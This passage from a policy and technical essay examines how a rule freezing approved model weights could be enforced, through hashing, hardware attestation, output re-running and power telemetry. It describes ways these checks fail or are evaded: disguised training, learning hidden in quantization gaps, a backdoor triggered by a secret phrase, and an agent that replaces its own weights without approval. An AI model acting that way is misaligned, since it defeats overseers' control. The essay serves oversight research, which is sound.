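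Spain's data protection authority took a similar position in February 2026. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains, an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it processes personal data remains legally responsible for that processing, however independently the agent works.

Responsibility could fall on either the developer or the operator, the organisation that runs the model. Anthropic is both when it serves Claude on its own systems. But Moonshot can't know whether an agent at a university has fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, so the university should be responsible in that case.

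EU law already transfers responsibility for AI systems in some cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider. CERRE concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to agents. A general office assistant, for example, might start ranking job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody had decided to use it for recruitment. A duty on whoever runs the model wouldn't depend on finding someone who decided to change its purpose.

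### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration and comes from no bill:

A law could let an operator use a model only if a named person has approved its architecture and the exact values of its persistent weights after seeing their test results. The operator would be the person or organisation that decides how the model runs. Persistent weights would be weights that remain available after a session ends, and a session would end when its task ends or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. These weights would include adapters and any runtime state that the model uses as weights, but not values that software can rebuild from approved weights and the text of the current request. Use would include work inside the operator's organisation, but not training or testing in which the model cannot affect anything outside the test. It would be no defence that an AI system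 changed the weights without instructions.

The clause lets a company restore an earlier version immediately, because those weights already have approval. It also does not cover prompts, notes or scaffolds. A saved fast-weight state, an adapter for one user and an agent that trains a copy of itself are harder to classify.

Suppose a customer-service model reads complaints on Monday, and its software reloads Monday's fast weights on Tuesday. The company needs approval unless Tuesday's request includes Monday's text. It could legally get the same fast weights by attaching all of that text. An inspector could then read everything that had shaped them, and the company could remove a false complaint and rebuild them, so the exception is useful even though it looks like a loophole. The 24-hour limit is a bigger problem because it is arbitrary and would force an agent on a week-long project to rebuild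 its fast weights from the text every day.

A generator turns a customer's 300-page manual into an adapter. The company may use the adapter for one session, but it needs approval to use it later without supplying the manual. The clause is probably too strict here, since every customer's adapter would need its own approval. A legislator could exempt adapters that serve only one customer, but a malicious customer could exploit the exemption, and one "customer" might be a company with 100,000 employees.

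A rule could let an agent fine-tune a copy of its model and test it in isolation, but require someone to approve the copy's exact weights before it does any other work, including the agent's own. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, edited versions replaced the model without such approval, so an operator that used them for real work would break the rule. The rule would fail if an agent moved the copy to a computer outside the company's control, because nobody would have decided how that copy runs. Making the last known operator responsible would fix this, though it might seem harsh if the company had taken every reasonable precaution.

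### A bright line at stored weights

The best argument for a bright line at stored weights is that it leaves little to judgement, because a model's weights either match the approved ones or don't. Developers can also tell in advance whether an update needs approval, so the rule gives them fairer notice than a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

Weights may deserve special treatment because they are hard to inspect and repair. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, compares an agent's weights, memory and written self-description, among other parts, by how difficult they are to govern:

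difficulty = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Each quantity on the right runs from 0 to 1. Tallam gives weights a rate of change of 0.20, an effect of 1, a reversibility of 0.10 and a visibility of 0.15, so their difficulty is 0.20 × 1 × 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 0.90. Memory scores 0.61 and the self-description only 0.02, because people can easily read it and change it back. But these inputs are illustrative guesses, and halving the rate of change for weights would reduce their score to 0.45, below memory's. The formula makes the argument easier to follow, but it can't establish that weights are the most important place to draw the line.

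### Approval of planned changes

Those who favor approving planned changes can reply that a bright-line rule treats a trivial correction the same as a complete retraining. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in US government agencies, warns that requiring full legal process for every minor adjustment would halt deployment. It would reserve that process for a "material model change", and suggests that a new architecture might need more scrutiny than retraining on new data.

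A plan can also cover changes that a rule about weights would miss. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes an agent for credit decisions whose model stays fixed while its scaffold improves. A software gate admits or rejects each proposed change and records the decision before any change goes into use. The researchers verified 90 of these logs. They link the design to the EU AI Act's exception for planned learning, and note that the Act's high-risk duties now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. But the gate doesn't check for bias, because the test data didn't include protected characteristics, so a lender relying on it could keep perfect records while its system treated applicants unfairly.

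Planned approval also requires predicting what learning will do. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put a reliable upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt one will arrive soon. Afdideh and colleagues say that a change plan cannot specify open-ended, continuous updates in advance. A provider might respond by writing a very broad plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how much their first assessment covers, since this determines how often they must repeat it.

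Even a careful plan can leave out effects on other products. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Another company's alarm system uses that estimate to adjust how closely it monitors the patient afterwards. The software's maker recalibrates its model as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives risk scores in a different range from the one its makers tested, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

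### Regulation of whole systems or capabilities

A regulator who examined the hospital's whole system would be more likely to notice the problem. CERRE suggests that guidance should consider changes to the model, its tools and prompts, its safeguards, and the people who oversee it. Replacing an expert reviewer with a junior employee could matter more than a small weight update.

Tallam's experiment shows why a regulator might also want to inspect memory. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam changed its self-description to favour quick, decisive answers and let it store memories of users who rewarded that style. Another model, GPT-4.1, then scored how decisive its answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memories, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change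 that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The model's weights never changed. The experiment used only five tasks and one model family, so the 68% figure may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment still shows that restoring one visible part of an agent may not restore its behaviour.

Existing product law fits this kind of drift poorly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that the EU's general test for modified products was designed for separate events such as software patches, whereas an agent can change a little after every task. The paper recommends taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour moves too far from the tested version. Without such records, a provider can't tell a lasting change from random variation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that continual learning could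 make the problem worse.

Regulating whole systems would cover the most risks but cost the most. Developers change prompts and tools constantly, and nobody has agreed how much change should trigger a new assessment. For general-purpose models, drawing the line at stored weights is a better start, because most companies already work that way and wouldn't have to wait for regulators to agree on capability thresholds. A change plan would work better for a hospital or lender that regularly retrains a model for one job. Neither approach would do much about an agent that becomes more capable by rewriting its own tools, so the most capable agents would also need tests of the complete system.

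## Checking that the approved weights are the ones in use

An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a stored weights file is the approved one, but it is harder to confirm that a running model uses that file with nothing added. Before a model runs, software copies its weights from storage to a server, often compresses them, and loads them into the memory of the chips that do the calculations, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The weights could change at any of these steps, or later while the model runs.

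### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that is commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. An inspector who has the hash of the approved weights can therefore check a company's file without having a copy of the weights.

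The calculation is quick compared with other work on large models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, fills

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that hashing a 15 GB model took about 27 seconds, a rate of 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, hashing the 140 GB file would take a little over four minutes.

Companies can reduce even this delay. In tests reported in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it afterwards added up to 53%. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that does the hashing on GPUs. The system splits a model into blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and then hashes the hashes together in pairs until one remains, which forms a Merkle tree.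 This was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on a conventional processor. The system can also give each layer its own hash, so an inspector could see, for example, that an update had changed only the last ten layers.

Because a hash doesn't show who approved a file, the approver signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation has published a format for signing the hashes of all the files in a model's folder, and Kliukovkin reports that NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. Under a static-weight rule, the person who approved a model could sign the hashes of its files in the same way.

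A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that either is safe. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, repeats a warning from 2004 that a hash only identifies a program and does not guarantee how it will behave. If a company had unknowingly approved a model that misbehaves on a secret phrase, like the one Qi and colleagues trained, every later hash would match. The inspector also has to trust the computer that does the hashing, since a rigged program could print the expected hash.

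### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantized copy of the weights that a developer signed. Quantizing stores each weight less precisely to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, the 140 GB model shrinks to about 35 GB. The smaller file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

An inspector could try to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 collections that contained a suitable file included enough information for someone else to repeat the compression exactly.

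Much of the difficulty comes from rounding. A calculator that keeps two significant digits can give two answers for 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.69 becomes 1.7, and adding 0.055 gives 1.755, which rounds to 1.8. If it rounds only at the end, 1.745 becomes 1.7. Processors also round at different steps depending on how a programmer built the compression software, and a few such differences are enough to change the hash.

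Part of the problem is incomplete documentation. The publisher of four otherwise well-documented collections of compressed files had left out the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model. After supplying these details, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, on one type of processor. They could not recreate the calibration file, which guides the rounding, even from the same text. They recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a list containing the hash of the original weights, the compression recipe, the calibration file's hash and the software settings. The list would also cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model.

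For a static-weight rule, testing and approving the compressed file itself would be simpler. The inspector could then compare hashes as usual, without repeating the compression. The signed list would still help when a customer compresses an approved model, because it would let an inspector check that compression was the only change.

### Between the disk and the chip

A check of the stored file can be out of date by the time the model runs. In Kliukovkin's proposed design for a widely used serving platform, software verifies the model once, when a server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change the file afterwards, and if only the model program restarts, it loads the file again without a new check.

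In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out a second gap. The main processor usually hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU, so someone could alter them on the way. Gan and Ghodsi's system closes this gap by hashing the weights in the GPU's memory.

Even that check verifies the weights only when they are loaded. A model that uses end-to-end test-time training overwrites some of its weights as it reads, so it could pass the check and be running on different weights a minute later, while the file on disk stayed the same.

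One remedy is to keep checking. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on users' own devices that examines randomly chosen layers at regular intervals. Suppose a model has 80 layers, one of them altered, and each check covers eight layers. A single check has a 10% chance of finding the change, and 44 checks have a chance of

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

This check detects changes that stay in place, but it would usually miss a model that updated its weights during a request and restored them a second later.

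### Signed reports from the processor

Some processors can report what they are running in a way that the computer's owner can't easily fake. This is attestation, and it requires a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the people who operate the machine can't read or change what is inside. Imamura explains how the evidence builds up:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software in it.
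2. The processor signs that hash with a key tied to the hardware. Certificates from the chip's maker let an inspector confirm that the key is genuine.
3. The inspector compares the hash with that of the software the company should be running. If the code is public and always builds to the same file, the inspector can calculate the expected hash independently.
4. The operating system logs the hash of each file it opens later. It combines each entry with the previous contents of a special register, so nobody can delete an entry without leaving a mismatch.
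5. The model server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the signed report.

The inspector can trust the last hash because the earlier steps show which program produced it. The GPU provides a separate signed report about its firmware and security settings. An inspector can send a random number for the processor to include in its report, which prevents a company from reusing an old one.

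Chantasantitam and colleagues built a working version with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Producing the signed reports took about a second. Hashing took much longer, so a session of 50 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model went from 227 to 256 seconds. A server that hashed its weights once and kept them in protected memory could run many sessions without hashing them again.

Attestation rules out later changes to the weights only if the server program cannot make them. The protected memory keeps outsiders from altering the weights, but it doesn't stop the program running inside it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) were able to train models in protected mode, though training was 10% to 13% slower. An inspector would therefore have to read the server's code and confirm that it cannot write to the weights.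 That is feasible for a program that only answers requests, but much harder for an agent that can write and run its own code, such as the model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues.

Attestation can also link safety test results to the weights that were tested. Imamura proposes running a test inside a protected area and signing the score together with the hash of the weights. An inspector could then compare that hash with the one from the live server without seeing the weights. A company could run many tests and show only the good results, so a rule would have to specify which tests count. Imamura's prototype only scanned a piece of Python code, and nobody has shown the full method working on a large model.

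### Costs and weaknesses of current hardware

Protected mode now slows ordinary use only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, compared the same machine with protection on and off, using up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Well-configured models ran 1% to 3% slower, and a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs lost about 1.5%. With standard software settings the loss could reach 30% to 40%, so a company that switched protection on without changing them might conclude that the rule greatly reduces performance. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports broadly similar losses for inference, under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

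Protection on several GPUs at once is recent. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the technology as limited to one GPU, which would have ruled it out for most large models. The B200 tests have since covered several GPUs in one machine, but not models spread over several machines. They measured speed without testing whether the protection holds.

The most serious weakness is that someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the key that signs its reports and then forge them, as researchers have shown. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the hardware. This is a problem for a static-weight rule, because a company that runs its own data centre has physical access and may have a reason to cheat. Regulators could require such companies to use an independent host, or could seal the machines and inspect them on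 site, but either would cost far more than a 3% loss of speed.

The inspector also has to trust the chip makers, their certificates and the design of the protected area. A government might not accept this if foreign companies made the chips.

### Weights that nobody can overwrite

Companies could instead make the weights difficult to change, partly by keeping them in read-only storage. Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, can attach a model to a server program as a read-only folder, so the program can't overwrite the stored copy. But the program still loads the weights into ordinary GPU memory, where it can change them. Restarting the program brings back the approved weights, but until then the model may be using altered ones.

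Building a model into a chip's circuits removes the writable copy of its weights. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip in February 2026 that contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the built-in weights requires manufacturing another chip.

Such a chip can still accept adapters, and Taalas says that its chip does. An ordinary adapter adds a matrix BA to a weight matrix W, and the output for an input x is

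(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The fixed circuits calculate Wx. A small writable memory holds the adapter matrices A and B, ordinary circuits calculate B(Ax), and the chip adds the two results. The model can therefore acquire new behaviour even though nobody can alter W. An inspector would have to check the adapter memory, as on a GPU, but that memory holds far fewer numbers than W.

A manufacturer could leave out the adapter memory. This would come closest to enforcing a static-weight rule physically, although the chip would still need writable memory for its context and other runtime state. But nobody could then retrain the model to fix a dangerous fault, so the owner would have to rely on prompts and filters or replace the hardware.

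"Model locking" is a different proposal, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights and a third party would hold the key needed to use them elsewhere. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, concede that it would not prevent misuse by the original developer. The hardware doesn't exist yet, and they cite an estimate that it needs one to five years of research.

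### Learning in the rounding gaps

A model that learns without any change to its released file is the hardest case for an inspector. *In-Cell Learning* achieves this by using the information that quantization discards.

A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Suppose the values available near one weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the file holds the code for 0.3. The method doesn't change that code but has the model calculate with, say, 0.34. An inspector who rounds 0.34 again gets 0.3, so the code matches.

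Training can't push a weight out of its interval, because the method calculates each one as

served weight = stored value + room × tanh(z)

The function tanh gives a number between −1 and 1. The room is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval minus a small safety margin, or 0.049 in this example. If tanh(z) is 0.8, the served weight is 0.3 + 0.049 × 0.8 = 0.3392. Training changes z, but no value of z can raise the weight above 0.349. Two small matrices, similar to those in an adapter, produce the z values for a whole layer.

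Tiny shifts in billions of weights can hold a lot of information. The researchers added 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts to published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models. In their largest test, on a 27B model they had quantized themselves, rounding the served weights again returned the original code for all 24 billion weights they checked. The 4-bit codes occupy 12.2 GB, and the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB. The researchers report two exceptions, one in each of two long series of updates, where one weight out of 1.4 billion left its rounding interval at the sixth update.

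For safety testing, the updated model is a different model. Over one cycle of six updates, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points, mostly because of the new material. The researchers write that they "do not claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". They do claim that deleting the extra file restores the approved model exactly, which is an advantage over ordinary retraining. They also suggest that the same gaps could hold changes in behaviour, or updates that a model directs itself.

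The researchers treat each update as a declared, numbered version, so the method isn't a trick for deceiving inspectors. But it would let a company get around a carelessly written rule. The company could show that the hash of its released file had never changed, and even that the served weights rounded back to the released codes, while the model learned something new every week. Either a hash of the exact served values or a list of every file the server had loaded would reveal the difference.

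A static-weight rule therefore has to name the served weights and every file that contributes to them. In the experiments, the complete set of served weights existed before the model was tested. Future software might instead add the update during each calculation, as software already can with adapters, so there would be no complete set in memory to hash. The inspector would then need the hashes of the released file, the added file and the program that combines them.

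### The inspector's record

Other parts of a system can change its output in the same way, so a useful record would cover more than weights.

| Item | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Hash of the file as served, its precision and the approver's signature | A replaced or newly compressed model |
| Added weights | Hash of each adapter or other update, the base model it belongs to and who uses it | In-cell updates and unapproved adapters |
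| Weights in memory | Time and result of each check after loading | Training while the model runs |
| Saved runtime state | Its hash, the text that produced it and when the company deletes it | Learning carried from one session to another |
| Architecture | Hashes of the configuration file and the model's code | Extra operations that leave the weights unchanged |
| Text handling | Hashes of the tokenizer and chat template | Changes to what the model receives |
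| Server software | Version, build settings and attestation report | Code that can overwrite weights |

Adapters need their own entries because the same adapter can have different effects on different models. Spoczynski and Melara call for checks that cover both the adapter and the base model and link the two. The system Chantasantitam and colleagues built includes adapters in its record of fine-tuning, but its record of a chat lists only the model, tokenizer, prompts, answers and history. An inspector would have to add the adapter to that list.

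The roughly 38 million fast weights in Qwen3.5-27B's runtime state would take up about 75 MB at 16 bits, which a computer can hash in a fraction of a second. But the state is different for every text, so there is no approved hash to compare it with. If the company keeps the text, an inspector can feed it to the approved model and check whether it produces the same state. The rounding differences that Liu and Tsai found between processors could affect this comparison too, so the inspector should use the same hardware and software or allow for small differences.

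The architecture entry lets an inspector detect changes like the toy model's extra step of adding 3, which left its weight unchanged. The software version matters for a similar reason, and it also identifies the code to check for a routine that writes to weights.

A large company would need to keep this record for thousands of servers. Suppose it has 10,000, and 50 of them run altered weights. An inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered server, and needs to check about 600 for a 95% chance. Attestation would help, because every server could send a signed report automatically. But a server the company never declared would send nothing, so inspectors would also have to look for signs of training in models' outputs and in how the company uses its computers.

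## Checking outputs and computer use for signs of training

An inspector can check a company's claim about which weights are loaded by testing the answers its models give, or by measuring how its chips use power, memory and the network. These checks can reveal large changes but have trouble detecting small updates, which a static-weight rule would also forbid.

### Re-running logged answers

An inspector can test whether the approved weights would have produced a sample of past answers. The inspector gives the approved model each original request together with the recorded answer. At each position, the model scores every possible next token, and the inspector compares those scores with the token the company's server picked. Because the answer already exists, the model can process all of it at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times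 as fast as generating the answer.

Even if a company is honest, its model's answers won't always match exactly, because of rounding differences. On a GPU, rounding depends on the order of additions, which varies with the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

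The Token-DiFR method allows for this by measuring how far each token is from the approved model's choice. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the highest total. An inspector who knows the random seed can reproduce those numbers. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the approved model picks the first token. If the server picked the second, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain, whereas a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs, in which more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

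The method detected 4-bit compression of a model almost perfectly from about 300 tokens, with false alarms held to 1%. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's cache of earlier text. For one Qwen model, the smallest faults could not be distinguished from ordinary differences between GPU types, but they became detectable when the inspector used the same hardware as the company.

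*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its tokens. Once every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. The record takes up 258 bytes, and an inspector can recalculate the values later. In the researchers' tests, the method distinguished different models, altered prompts and two levels of numerical precision without error. Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed threshold doesn't work for subtler changes such as quantization. Their own version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. This kind of fingerprint also shows only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

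TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning project that used it to check text generated on contributors' computers, which the organisers had no reason to trust. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The contributors didn't know which answers the organisers would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

These error rates make a static-weight rule look easier to enforce than it would be, because they come from tests of swapped models, compression and faulty sampling rather than further training. Ong and colleagues warn that slight updates from fine-tuning are much harder to detect. Teaching a model one new fact may leave nearly all its other answers unchanged. In-cell learning might be easier to detect, since it can move a weight about as far as 4-bit rounding does, but nobody appears to have tested this.

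Re-running also depends on an accurate log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all traffic on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The company keeps the text and the inspector keeps only the hashes, so the company can't rewrite an answer later without causing a mismatch. When the inspector picks a hash, the company sends the matching text to a secure facility for re-running, and the inspector never reads the customer's conversation. The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device wouldn't stop secret training inside the building, but it would make getting the results out unrecorded hard.

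### How many answers to check

Suppose 1% of a company's answers come from altered weights, and each re-run detects the change with probability 0.9. A randomly chosen answer then exposes the company with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that 300 samples catch at least one altered answer is

1 − 0.991³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

The result is nearly the same whether the company gave a million answers or a billion. If the answers average 500 tokens, the inspector has to process 150,000 tokens, which costs about a dollar at prices of a few dollars per million tokens.

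Subtle updates are much harder to detect. If each re-run detects the change with probability 0.1, the inspector has only a 26% chance of finding it with 300 samples, and needs about 2,700 to get back to 93%.

Tests can also raise false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would raise about three false alarms in 300 samples, roughly as many as the real detections in the first example (300 × 0.009 = 2.7), so a single flagged answer would prove very little. A stricter test that wrongly flags one honest answer in 100,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of raising any false alarm in 300 samples, but it would also miss more real changes.

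The samples must come from everything the model does. If a company uses altered weights only for its own research, sampling the model's answers to customers will not reveal them, no matter how many are sampled.

### Tests through the interface

Some tests need only the ordinary interface that customers use. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the approved model and one from the live service. Suppose two answers from the same set are 40% alike on average, while answers from different sets are 35% alike. The test adds the two within-set figures and subtracts twice the figure between sets:

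0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10

Comparing outputs from identical models should give a result near zero, apart from chance variation. An inspector could collect the first set of outputs on the day of approval and wouldn't need the weights afterwards, which suits companies that keep their weights secret.

Another test draws one answer from the service and about 100 from a reference copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the reference model gives each. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. This test couldn't reliably detect 8-bit compression, so it would probably miss many small updates.

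Interface tests also can't show why answers have changed. A new system prompt or safety filter, which a static-weight rule allows, could produce the same result as new weights. A company that recognised an inspector's requests could handle them differently from everybody else's. These tests are cheap enough to run every day, but they are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation.

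### Cryptographic proofs of inference

In principle, a company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that each output came from the same weights. It would first publish a commitment, which binds it to specific weights without revealing them. It would then produce a mathematical proof for each output, which anyone could check without seeing the weights.

The cost is still prohibitive for large models. For one calculation with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the system zkLLM took 986 seconds in one stage and 803 seconds in another. Since every token needs its own calculation, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take

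2,000 × 986 seconds ≈ 23 days

for the first stage and almost 19 days for the second. A more general system took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. TOPLOC, by comparison, adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. The figures for the proofs date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to keep up with a chatbot.

Such proofs may have problems besides speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research in which a "hollow" model could pass them with little computation. Even a perfect proof covers only the answer it comes with, so it can't reveal a second copy of the model training elsewhere in the building.

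### Telling training from inference

To find that second copy, an inspector can look for physical differences between training and inference. Inference needs only a forward pass, which turns input into output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token. The chip then overwrites the weights, spending most of that time moving numbers in and out of memory, so power use briefly dips.

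GPUs already report their power use, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried 20 families of methods for disguising training over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. Detection stayed at 99.6% or better for training spread over several GPUs. It fell to between 43% and 87% when someone who had studied the classifier used disguises that were new to it.

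The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs running only inference would produce 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. An inspector would have to raise the threshold or investigate only GPUs that triggered repeated alarms. A more basic problem is that the company's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

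Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that would survive such tampering by timing how quickly a GPU completes set tasks and accesses its memory. The timings can indicate that a GPU is busy, but an inspector needs to know more than that.

Inspectors can avoid relying on the company's software by using their own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which made the training 28% to 69% slower.

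Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor differently. The company declares what a GPU will do, the inspector records the current during that work, and a monitor raises an alarm if later readings look different. The monitor needs no examples of hidden training. It caught all 188 training episodes Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one GPU and a very small model with a short list of permitted tasks, whereas a commercial server handles far more varied work.

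When the original recordings already contained training, the monitor later missed hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

An alarm also doesn't prove that any weights changed. The monitor flagged training runs that discarded every update as readily as runs that kept their updates. A static-weight rule would allow runs that discarded every update, so the inspector would still have to compare the weights before and after a run.

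Large training runs leave a trace in the power supply of a whole building because thousands of GPUs calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looked for this rhythm and found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise in the paper was still detected 87% of the time over a full day, and in a small experiment it required 93% more computation to train a model equally well. But the power data was simulated, and the method detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so it may also flag permitted work with a similar rhythm, such as processing large batches of documents.

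Inspectors could also restrict the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve models but not train large ones. Such a limit would be harder to fake than most chip readings. However, it depends on how today's models work, and a company could split a large training run among several sites. It would also do little to prevent an update small enough to run on one machine.

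### Reinforcement learning and small updates

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it really is inference, as the model writes the answers it will learn from.

By a rough calculation, writing answers can take up most of the chip time in this kind of training. Training on a token takes about three times as much chip time as processing a token of existing text. Writing a new token takes three to five times as much, because the model has to produce tokens one after another. If a company trains on every answer, writing takes up 50% to 63% of the chip time. If it trains on only one answer in four, the model writes about four tokens for each one it trains on, and writing takes up 80% to 87%.

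The two parts can also happen in different places. *INTELLECT-2* describes a project in which separate machines generated the text as ordinary inference, so an inspector watching only those machines would see nothing unusual. In Cursor's live retraining, Composer learns from sessions with paying users, so the text is generated in the course of serving customers. An inspector would have the best chance of detecting the training by finding the machines that calculate the updates or noticing new weights arriving at the servers. Gargiulo and Kulp tested several kinds of fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so their 97% may not apply to it.

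Training an adapter leaves an even weaker trace. A common training method stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains, so training a whole model takes several times as much memory as running it. For an adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the model, the extra memory is hardly noticeable, and the dip in power is shorter because the chip has fewer numbers to overwrite. When Gargiulo and Kulp mixed adapter training with ordinary inference, their improved classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. The 43% result in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments also came from adapter training.

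Some changes to a model's weights involve no training. A generator can produce an adapter in a single forward pass, and the model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues wrote new values without calculating gradients. A detector that looks for backward passes could miss both. It might also flag test-time training, which a rule could allow if the software restores the original weights afterwards.

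### A draft treaty that restricts training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement that relies heavily on telling training from inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would let people keep using existing models but ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

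The draft covers successor models, which a plain static-weight rule leaves out, but it is much looser about small updates. At six operations per parameter for each token, a 27B model could train on

10²² ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 billion tokens

before anyone had to approve it. A few hundred examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

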